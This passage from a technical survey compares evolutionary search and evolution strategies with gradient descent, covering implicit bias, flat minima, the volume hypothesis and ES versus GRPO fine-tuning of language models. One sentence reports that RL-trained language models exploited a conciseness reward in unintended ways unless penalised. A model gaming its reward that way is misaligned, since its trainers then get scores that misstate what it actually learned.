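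Salimans and colleagues make a similar point with a linear model that receives every input twice. The model has twice as many weights, so the squared cosine roughly halves, but training proceeds exactly as before once the noise and learning rate are scaled down to match, because the extra weights only add flat directions. However, noise also accumulates in flat directions, and in large models it can carry the weights far from their starting point.

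In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured how closely the evolution strategy's (ES) gradient estimate matched the exact gradient on a network with about 3.3 million weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 10,000 perturbations per step, the ES estimate had a correlation of 3.9% with the exact gradient for the same batch of images. The exact gradients for two different batches had a correlation of only 39% with each other. After 2,000 steps, ES reached 96.99% accuracy and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 98.69%.

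Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to SGD until its correlation with the exact gradient matched that of ES. Given the same batches, the two methods had almost identical learning curves, including the small fluctuations. This is good evidence that ES with a small σ (here 0.002) behaves like noisy SGD, at least on this task. Noisy SGD with a correlation of 20% came close to ordinary SGD after 40,000 steps (98.99% against 99.11%), but ES needed about 274,000 perturbations per step to reach that correlation.

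The formula predicts 5.5% and about 136,000 perturbations, but the measured values are 3.9% and 274,000. Both measurements fit the formula if only half of the perturbations count. Drawing perturbations in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, would explain this, since the second of each pair adds no new direction. Salimans and colleagues use such pairs, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention them.

Using thousands of evaluations per step is inefficient when backpropagation can compute the gradient. In reinforcement learning, however, gradient methods also have to estimate the gradient from trial runs. Salimans and colleagues argue that the variance of a simple estimate grows almost in proportion to episode length, while the variance of the evolution strategies (ES) estimate does not grow with it. On simulated robots and most Atari games, ES matched gradient-based methods using at most about ten times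 as much data.

### Accepting or rejecting one mutation at a time

Whitelam and colleagues derive a similar result for search with a single parent. The search accepts a mutation δ with probability min(1, exp(−βΔL)), where ΔL is the change in loss. They let the mutation size σ shrink towards zero, so that the loss is almost linear over the length of a mutation and ΔL ≈ δ·∇L.

The average movement follows from comparing opposite mutations, δ and −δ, which are equally likely. One goes downhill and always survives. The other goes uphill and survives with probability of about 1 − β|δ·∇L|. If both always survived, they would cancel on average, so the net movement comes from the rejected uphill mutations. Averaged over all δ, the weights change in one generation by

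−(βσ²/2) ∇L

plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each weight. This is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2 and added noise.

If β is infinite, every uphill mutation fails and the average change is

−(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/‖∇L‖

with noise of variance σ²/2. The direction is the same, but the average step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

At finite β, shrinking the mutation size σ slows the average movement and the noise equally, so individual runs stay noisy however small the mutations are. At infinite β, the average movement is proportional to σ and the variance to σ², so the noise fades as σ shrinks and each run approaches a gradient-descent path.

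To check this numerically, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, using infinite β. The average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent with normalised steps, though the largest weights differed somewhat. The mutations had a standard deviation of about 2.5 millionths, so the evolutionary runs took ten million generations to match a million steps of gradient descent. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was also almost identical to the gradient-trained network. At finite β, individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, but their average still roughly followed it.

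### Selection on existing variation

Natural selection acts on variation that a population already has, and this variation need not be equal in all directions. The geneticist Russell Lande described the result in 1979 with the equation

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of trait means, such as mean height and mean weight, and Δz̄ is its change in one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and the gradient is that of ln W̄ with respect to the trait means. The matrix G contains the variances and covariances of the traits, counting only variation that offspring inherit additively.

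The derivation of the ES gradient also gives a special case of this equation. If copies of a network reproduce in proportion to a positive fitness F, the mean of the next generation is

θ + σE[Fε]/E[F] = θ + σ² ∇ln J(θ)

which is Lande's equation with equal, uncorrelated variation σ² in every direction.

G can turn the response away from the gradient unless it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. Selection for an increase in the first trait alone, with gradient (1, 0), changes the means by (1, 0.9), so the second trait increases almost as much. Selection for (1, −1) changes them by only (0.1, −0.1), because few individuals combine a high value of one trait with a low value of the other. The response never points towards lower mean fitness, but it has no component in any direction that lacks inherited variation.

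This can change the endpoint as well as the speed. Let fitness in the two-weight network be e^(−L), and suppose a narrowly spread population has ten times as much variance in a as in b. If these variances stay fixed and the mean changes only slightly each generation, it moves from (2, 0.1) to about (2.38, 0.42), whereas gradient flow from the same start reaches about (2.06, 0.49). In real populations, selection and mutation also change G.

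### Choosing the best of many mutants

Models of adaptation by the biologists John Gillespie and Allen Orr assume that mutations are rare and selection is strong, so each mutation spreads or disappears independently of the others. Drawing on these models, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, define a class of algorithms that test random mutations separately, without combining them, and keep the best. They argue that as the number of mutants grows to infinity, the best small mutation converges to the SGD step for the same batch, provided that the loss is smooth and the gradient is not zero. This is because a smooth loss is nearly linear over a small region, so the lowest point within a fixed distance lies almost exactly in the direction of steepest descent.

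By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, finding a mutant within 30 degrees of the gradient in 100 dimensions takes about 10³¹ random attempts. They argue that training can work with far fewer mutants, because SGD steps from small batches also vary in direction, typically by about 80 degrees for batches of four images. With 20 mutants per step, a network of 9,854 weights passed 60% accuracy on handwritten digits after 800 steps. This shows that a small population can train a network, but not that it closely follows SGD.

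Kucharavy and colleagues also doubt that combining mutations, as ES does, is useful. They found that mutations which improve a network are about as close to perpendicular to each other as random ones. But the ES calculation predicts the same result. In 10,000 dimensions, two improving mutations share such a small component along the gradient that the angle between them looks random. Averaging many of them preserves this component, while the rest largely cancels. For a linear reward with a million weights, the best of 10,000 mutations has a cosine of about 0.004 with the gradient, compared with 0.1 for the ES average of all 10,000.

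### What happens when the assumptions fail

For any fixed σ, the small-mutation argument fails near a stationary point, because the slope vanishes there while the curvature does not. Kucharavy and colleagues found that about half of random mutations improved an untrained network, as expected on a slope, but none improved a network at its optimum. Larger mutations can also cross a barrier, as in the Jump function, whereas gradient descent with small steps cannot.

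A loss that is not smooth may have no useful gradient to approximate. If a model with one weight scores 1 when the weight is positive and 0 otherwise, the slope is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent never moves. Single-parent search with tiny mutations wanders at random until it crosses zero. ES has a slope to follow because the blurred score rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When the weight is far below zero, however, this slope is too small to measure.

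The average of many evolutionary runs can be a network that no single run produces. In the two-weight network, gradient descent from (1, −1) converges to the saddle at the origin. Small mutations push individual evolutionary runs off the line b = −a, and about half end near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1). Their average also lies near the origin, but the network with these average weights has a loss of about 0.5, while the individual networks have almost none. Whitelam and colleagues' equation for the average uses the gradient at the average weights instead of the average of the runs' gradients. The two are equal if the loss is quadratic, and close if the runs stay close together.

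Recombination can produce changes unrelated to the local gradient. The networks (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss and zero gradient, but uniform crossover between them can produce (2, 2), which has a loss of 4.5. Lande's equation still allows for sexual reproduction because it assumes that the traits stay normally distributed around their mean.

Evolution can also change a network's topology, meaning its units and connections. Adding a third weight c = 1 to the two-weight network leaves its output unchanged but gives the landscape a new dimension, a change that gradient descent on a and b cannot make. Whitelam and colleagues exclude methods that change topology from their result.

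If the objective changes during training, each small step may follow the current gradient without approaching a fixed minimum. For example, if one player adjusts a to raise ab while another adjusts b to lower it, the point (a, b) circles the origin.

### Same direction, different endpoint

Whitelam and colleagues conclude that, where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore generalise in the same way. For a fixed σ, however, the correspondence holds only for a limited time, after which small differences in direction can accumulate. Reaching zero training loss does not remove these differences if many minima fit the data equally well.

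The methods can also differ in how long their starting point affects them. With the weight penalty μ = 0.01, gradient flow in the two-weight network never leaves the branch where it starts. Single-parent search at finite β eventually visits weights in proportion to exp(−βL), wherever it started, so it spends equal time on both branches. When β is large, crossing between branches takes extremely long, so a run of ordinary length would still depend on where it started.

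Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk using evolution strategies, which produced many gaits, including walking sideways and backwards. They say these sideways and backward gaits never appear with TRPO, a gradient-based method.

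## How a method chooses among equally good solutions

When many weight settings give zero loss, the one a run reaches depends on the method's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. This bias can arise from the way the method moves through weight space, even when no term in the loss favours one solution.

### The smallest solution in linear regression

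A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example perfectly, so the zero-loss solutions form a straight line. The gradient of the squared loss is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction. Starting from zero weights, it reaches (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin.

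The same argument works for any number of examples, as long as the weights outnumber them. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, and so is ŵ, the endpoint of a run from zero. Two zero-loss solutions can differ only by a vector v that is perpendicular to every input, because otherwise their outputs on the training data would differ. It follows that v is perpendicular to ŵ, and any other solution has squared length

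‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖²

Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. From any other start, it finds the solution closest to that start, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. In the example, a run from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8). SGD from the same start reaches the same solution if it reaches zero loss, since each batch gradient is also a weighted sum of inputs.

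Changing how a step is measured changes the solution. Suppose every weight moves by the same amount per step, each in the direction that lowers the loss. From zero, the two weights stay equal and reach (1.67, 1.67), the solution whose largest weight is smallest. If only the weight with the steepest slope moves, the run ends at (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. All three solutions fit the training example, but for a new input of (1, 0) they predict 1, 1.67 and 0. (With several training examples, the last two rules no longer guarantee the smallest solution by their own measures.)

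In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe an update rule designed to favour sparse solutions, in which most weights are near zero. It multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's size, so small weights hardly move unless reducing the loss requires it. In the example, with a power of one and tiny steps from (0.001, 0.001), training ends near (0.050, 2.475).

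In the two-weight network, which multiplies its weights instead of adding them, gradient flow only approximately finds the closest solution. From (2, 0.1), it ends near (2.06, 0.49), while the closest minimum is near (2.09, 0.48).

### Adam, Muon and Shampoo

The logistic loss, which is common in classification, never reaches zero. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the implicit bias determines the direction in which they grow. Vardi reports that under gradient flow this direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. In gradient descent with a small learning rate, convergence is generally very slow, with the remaining gap after T steps shrinking only as 1/log T.

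The theorem for nonlinear networks is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If the loss becomes small enough, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but this direction need not even be a local maximum of the margin.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so that weights with steep and shallow slopes move at similar speeds. Muon does something comparable for whole weight matrices. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that both also favour large margins, but relative to different measures of the weights' size. Gradient descent maximises the margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights, and Adam for a given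 size of the largest weight. For two variants of Muon, the measure is a mixture of norms. The result for Adam assumes a decaying learning rate and omits the small constant that Adam normally adds for numerical stability.

The difference can change predictions. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2) and belongs to the positive class. The Euclidean margin is largest for weights in the direction (1, 2), and Adam's margin is largest for weights in the direction (1, 1). Both classify the training example correctly, but the first classifies the input (−1, 0.6) as positive and the second classifies it as negative.

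In experiments on nonlinear networks, SGD and Adam also reach different solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) argues that SGD tends to find simple solutions while Adam learns a richer set of features. This matters when a simple feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. On six benchmark datasets with such features, Adam did better than SGD on several test measures.

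Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo on small networks that learned three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn. Unlike the other two, Shampoo takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. In each of ten trials, all three optimisers started from identical weights, yet the network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its hidden representations occupied fewer dimensions. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately, so the difference probably does not come from one badly chosen learning rate. They present the experiment as an illustration, and it does not establish how large the effect is in modern networks.

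### Step size as a filter

Even when two runs use the same rule, a larger step can rule out some of the minima. Near a minimum, as near a saddle, each gradient step multiplies a small displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and so a minimum is stable only if

η < 2/λ

for its largest curvature λ, which researchers call its sharpness. If the step is larger, the run jumps back and forth across the valley and lands farther from the minimum each time.

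In the two-weight network, the minimum near (2.06, 0.49) has a sharpness of 4.46, so it is stable only for step sizes below about 0.45. A run with η = 0.6 cannot settle there, because each step multiplies a small displacement across the valley by about −1.7. At this step size, stable minima have a sharpness below 3.33, so on the positive branch a must lie between 0.58 and 1.73. Starting from (2, 0.1) with η = 0.6, the output ab goes from 0.2 to 2.17, −0.49, 0.76 and then almost exactly 1. The loss more than triples before it falls, and the run ends near (1.08, 0.93), where the sharpness is 2.02. No minimum is stable when η is above 1, because even the flattest minima, such as (1, 1), have a sharpness of 2.

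The oscillation moves the weights towards flatter minima. At a minimum of this network, the sharpness equals √(D² + 4), where D is the imbalance a² − b². Every moderate overshoot reduces the imbalance, which lowers the sharpness of the minima the weights can reach.

### The edge of stability

In larger networks, gradient descent often runs into this limit during ordinary training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the sharpness in networks trained on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. With standard architectures on CIFAR-10, every reasonable step size led to it. The descent lemma, which guarantees a lower loss at every step, does not cover such training because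 it requires η ≤ 1/ℓ, where ℓ is at least as large as the sharpness.

The two-weight network does not fully reproduce this, since the run with η = 0.6 ended well below the limit of 3.33. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that other well-understood losses, such as matrix factorisation, often leave a similar gap. They constructed a simple function whose runs do finish just below 2/η and proved why, at least within a large region. There is still no single accepted explanation for neural networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several proposals, including one in which higher-order curvature pushes the weights back towards flatter regions. It also finds that the threshold needs a correction that depends on the optimiser.

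### Minibatch noise and flat minima

Small batches can lower the step-size limit. Suppose the two-weight network is trained on two equally common examples, one with input and target 0 and one with input and target √2. The average loss is still ½(ab − 1)². If SGD uses one example at a time, the first example never changes the weights, and the second has twice the average curvature. A minimum is then stable only if η is below 1/λ instead of 2/λ. With η = 0.3, full-batch gradient descent can settle near (2.06, 0.49), but SGD with batches of one cannot settle there.

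Large steps and small batches also keep the sharpness lower in real networks during SGD, according to the 2021 edge-of-stability paper, although the sharpness does not level off at a fixed value as it does in full-batch training.

Many researchers think flat minima help networks generalise. Pascanu and colleagues trace the argument to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who reasoned that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely and so have a shorter description. But sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. The two-weight networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, although the second is about fifty times as sharp. If flatness correlates with test accuracy, the cause may therefore be some other effect of large steps or small batches.

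*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) treats batch noise as a kind of temperature. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, SGD would sample weights at random, favouring those with low loss. Its chance of being in a given minimum would then depend on both the minimum's depth and the volume of weight space around it. Actual SGD noise isn't so uniform. In the example above, it disappears once ab = 1, so a run that has settled at a sharp but stable minimum stays there.

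### SGD against a quasi-Newton method

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that plans its steps using curvature estimated from recent changes in the gradient. L-BFGS then searches along its chosen direction for the step that lowers the loss most. Yu and Morozov trained four architectures on MNIST: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. For each architecture and method, they ran 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

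The quasi-Newton runs reached much lower training loss than the SGD runs, but the two methods had similar test losses when Yu and Morozov took each network from the point in training where its test loss was lowest. They then looked for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each method. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine curves, which an optimiser adjusted to keep the loss low. They call the highest loss on this curved path the "barrier", which is not the straight-line barrier used elsewhere in this text. These barriers were higher between quasi-Newton solutions than between SGD solutions in every architecture except the autoencoder, even when they compared each network at its lowest test loss.

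The quasi-Newton solutions also had larger weights and lay farther apart. In a two-dimensional projection, the overfitted quasi-Newton networks were clearly separate from the SGD solutions. With the networks that had the lowest test loss, the separation almost disappeared for the fully connected and convolutional architectures but remained for the other two. Much of the difference in the fully connected and convolutional networks may therefore come from how long the quasi-Newton method trained.

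The experiment shows that two methods can reach similar test loss but end in different places, though it does not isolate the cause. SGD used batches of 64 images, while the quasi-Newton method used all the training data at every step, so the methods differed in noise as well as in their use of curvature. The quasi-Newton method also searches for the best step, so it can shorten its steps whenever the valley becomes steeper, which removes the filter described above.

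### Does the landscape do most of the choosing?

The volume hypothesis is a rival explanation that gives the optimiser a much smaller role. If some functions occupy far more of weight space than others, almost any method that fits the training data will probably find one of these common functions. According to the hypothesis, these functions also generalise well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) relates the hypothesis to flat minima, which are by definition surrounded by large regions of similarly low error.

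The most direct evidence comes from comparing functions one by one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each of several settings and identified each function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples. They counted how often SGD found each function and estimated how often random weights would produce it among networks that fit the training data. These probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the functions that were most likely under random sampling. Adam and other variants gave similar results, with slight but measurable differences. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines the main pattern and the optimiser makes smaller adjustments. However, the random-sampling estimates rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide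 networks.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the idea with a "guess and check" method, which draws all the weights at random until a network fits every training example. They also tried two gradient-free searches, described in the slides for their 2023 talk of the same name. One changes a single weight at a time. The other adds Gaussian noise to the weights and keeps the result if the loss falls, which is single-parent evolution at infinite β. With few training examples, the guess-and-check and single-weight methods had about the same test accuracy as SGD.

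*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reports that this agreement between SGD and guess and check depended on poor starting weights for SGD. The experiment trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. These weights are so large that the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network fits its data, so SGD stops with a small margin. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change which class it predicts.

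Random sampling and gradient descent can also choose different weights in the two-weight network. Suppose random sampling draws a and b uniformly between −10 and 10 and keeps every pair whose output is within a small tolerance of 1. For each value of a, the range of acceptable values of b is proportional to 1/|a|, so the logarithm of |a| is spread evenly among the accepted pairs. Only about 30% of them have |a| between ½ and 2, whereas gradient flow from small random weights almost always ends very close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both methods find nearly the same function here, but in a larger network they may find different ones.

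*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, whereas Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical random solutions often matched SGD. Guess and check is impractical with hundreds of examples, so Pakman and colleagues counted the networks at each accuracy level with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. To make the counting feasible, they restricted every weight to 1 or −1. The algorithm walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, with a correction that steers it away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The strength of the correction needed at each level shows how many networks that level contains.

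The table gives results for the smallest of their three architectures. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate of a typical random network divided by that of a network trained with gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
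| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in percentage points shrinks with more data. But the ratio of errors grows on MNIST and shrinks on Fashion-MNIST, so it is less clear that the optimiser matters less as data increases. With 600 images, gradient descent still has an advantage of 9 to 14 percentage points in this architecture.

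There are also theoretical reasons to expect volume to favour simple functions. If a small network can explain the data, a larger network can implement the same function in a vast number of ways, since many of its weights have little or no effect. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network with width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those with bounded weights that fit n training examples. If a network with width w and depth d can produce the data, the error rate of the random network is at most of the order of

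wdWD/n

ignoring logarithms and some constants. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. Random solutions can therefore generalise with far fewer examples than weights, though the bound still requires a lot of data and does not show that they do as well as trained networks.

Random solutions can generalise worse than those found by gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that for matrix factorisation, guess and check generalises worse as width increases, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, but generalises better as depth increases. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also found that depth helped typical random solutions, in small networks that learned to separate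 spirals. Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt both random and trained networks. On present evidence, the landscape can rule out most functions that generalise badly, but how much the optimiser then matters depends on the architecture and the task.

### Common phenotypes and flat peaks

Evolution has a similar bias towards common phenotypes. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, the organism's observable form, and some phenotypes have vastly more genotypes than others. In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) modelled this with RNA molecules, whose sequences fold into particular shapes. They found that the time a shape takes to appear in a population is roughly inversely proportional to the share of sequences that produce it. A shape with a million times as many sequences as another therefore tends to appear about a million times sooner, and it can take over the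 population before a fitter but rarer shape has appeared.

A high mutation rate also favours flat regions, because offspring there are more likely to survive their mutations. Suppose one genotype replicates 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of its mutations are fatal, compared with 30% for the slower one. If each offspring carries U mutations on average, the two lineages grow in proportion to 1.5e^(−0.8U) and e^(−0.3U). The slower genotype outgrows the faster one once U exceeds about 0.81.

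Wilke and colleagues (2001) demonstrated this with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved one population at a low mutation rate and one at a rate four times higher. In 12 of the pairs, the main genotype from the low-rate population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these pairs competed at increasing mutation rates, the slower genotype won in all 12 once the rate was high enough. It occupied a lower but flatter peak, and they called the effect "survival of the flattest".

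Evolution strategies also favour flatter minima, because the smoothed loss they follow penalises curvature. For small σ, the penalty is approximately σ²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The step size in gradient descent only rules out minima whose largest eigenvalue is above 2/η, whereas this penalty also favours the flatter of two stable minima.

Lehman and colleagues (2018) argued that evolution strategies are more than an approximation to gradient descent. They found that the two methods can reach different regions of weight space, and that networks trained with evolution strategies to control a walking humanoid withstood random changes to their weights better than gradient-trained ones.

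## Evolved and gradient-trained networks compared

For years, researchers could compare evolved and gradient-trained networks only at small sizes. Qiu and colleagues recount that in 2017, Such and colleagues got encouraging results on networks of up to about four million weights, using a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover. Most researchers assumed that evolutionary methods could not search the billions of weights in a language model.

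### Language models with billions of weights

Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption by training every weight of seven language models, which had between half a billion and eight billion weights, on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They used the same ES settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each. ES was the most accurate method on all seven. On a model with three billion weights, it solved 60.5% of the puzzles, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more probable.

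A later comparison did not reproduce this lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' version of ES against a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two models on Countdown and on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by less than five percentage points. Both groups trained the same two models on Countdown, with these accuracies:

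| Model | Experiment | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two groups' ES results differ by less than two points, while their GRPO results differ by 23. The large lead that Qiu and colleagues found for ES therefore seems to depend on how well GRPO worked in their setup. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or accuracy measurement may explain the disagreement. Both experiments still show that ES can train models of this size.

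Models with similar scores can also behave differently. Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for giving concise answers and found that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward in unintended ways unless they added a penalty. ES kept the models' behaviour reasonable without the penalty. They attribute this to ES improving the average score of many nearby networks, which is harder to exploit than a single network's score.

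### Four tasks from one starting point

Hoy and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the solutions that ES and GRPO reach. They started both methods from the same language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4.02 billion weights. The tasks were Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training examples. ES used 30 perturbed copies of the model per step, and GRPO generated eight answers per prompt.

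| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.5% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 86.6% |
| ES, 100 steps | 75.1% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 87.2% |
| ES, 300 steps | 78.6% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 88.1% |

ES needed more computation than GRPO to get these results. Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of ES used 3.7 times as much computation as a GRPO run, and 300 steps used 11 times as much.

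Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better. Hoy and colleagues also trained the model on all four tasks in sequence, with three random seeds for each method. Before any training, they measured the same model's mathematics accuracy as 61.4% in the ES experiments and 66.2% in the GRPO experiments, so a gap of about five points can come from measurement alone. On chemistry, GRPO led by seven points when the model was trained only on that task, but ES led by ten in the sequential experiments. The evidence supports the claim that the two methods reach similar accuracy, but it doesn't support ranking them.

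### How evolution strategies drift

ES changed the weights far more than GRPO did. After the Countdown stage, 88% of the weights in the GRPO model were within 0.00001 of their original values, compared with 4% in the ES model. As training continued through the four tasks, the ES model stayed between 87 and 107 times as far from the original model as the GRPO model.

Most of the ES distance comes from random drift. Consider a flat direction, in which moving the weights has no effect on the reward, and let uₙ be the component of the nth perturbation in that direction. One ES step moves the network along it by

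(α/N) Σ Zₙuₙ

where α is the learning rate, N the number of copies and Zₙ their normalised scores. The uₙ are independent random numbers with variance 1, and the scores do not depend on them. The variance of the movement is therefore α²/N² times the sum of the squared scores. Normalising the scores makes that sum equal to N, so the variance is α²/N. If nearly all of the d directions in weight space are flat, the squared length of a step is about α²d/N. The random movements in different steps are independent, so their squared lengths add up on average, and after T steps

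squared distance ≈ α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the squared distance is 7,500 and the distance is 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. The later tasks provide three more checks, because each added another 100 steps:

| Training so far | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| + mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
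| + chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| + BoolQ | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula does not contain the reward, and because the algorithm rescales the scores at every step, the network drifts just as fast when the differences between scores are pure noise as when they are informative. In a longer run of 500 steps, the squared distance grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, at 96% of the predicted rate. For a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights, the figure was 102%. The exceptions were the weights in the normalisation layers, a tiny fraction of the total. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if curvature held them in place. The model trained with GRPO stopped moving away from the original model after about 50 steps.

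The same drift occurs along the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight network. At (2, ½) the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there. ES with Hoy and colleagues' settings moves along the curve at random, typically by about 0.00137 in 100 steps. Smoothing also pulls the network towards (1, 1), but moves it only about a twentieth as far in that time. The language model also typically drifts by about 0.00137 in each flat direction, but it has about four billion such directions, so its total drift is about 0.00137 × √(4 billion), which is again about 87.

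### How much the two updates have in common

Rewards can account for only a tiny part of the distance of 87 that ES covers in 100 steps. In any given direction, the average movement per step is α times the average product of Zₙ and uₙ. This average product cannot exceed 1, because Zₙ and uₙ each have a mean square of 1. With α = 0.00075, the rewards can therefore have guided the network over a distance of at most 100 × 0.00075 = 0.075, and the rest is drift. GRPO's whole update had a length of 1.00, so ES reached similar accuracy with a guided movement less than a tenth as long.

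The ES and GRPO updates were also nearly perpendicular. After training on Countdown, the cosine of the angle between them was 0.0001. That is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random directions in four billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.000016. Even so, ES had moved only about 0.009 in the direction in which GRPO had moved 1.00.

Hoy and colleagues propose that the two methods have similar accuracy because both reach the same optimum in the few directions that matter to the task, while ES drifts in all the others. Their measurements do not fit the simplest version of this explanation. If GRPO had moved only in the directions that matter and ES had matched it there, the cosine would be about 1/87, or 0.011, which is over a hundred times the measured value. They get close to the measured cosine by assuming about 100 relevant directions, but their calculation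 works only if GRPO moved no further in each of these directions than ES drifts. GRPO's whole update would then be about 0.014 long instead of 1.00.

This has at least two possible explanations. Most of GRPO's movement may also be irrelevant to accuracy, with both methods making the same small useful change, or ES may have found a different change that works equally well. Nobody has isolated the useful part of each update, so the comparison does not show whether the two models learned Countdown in the same way.

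### Whether the two models share a basin

Hoy and colleagues blended the ES and GRPO models after each of the four tasks, and the blends were never much less accurate than the original models. They conclude that both methods stayed in the same basin. This is plausible, but sharing a basin is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds.

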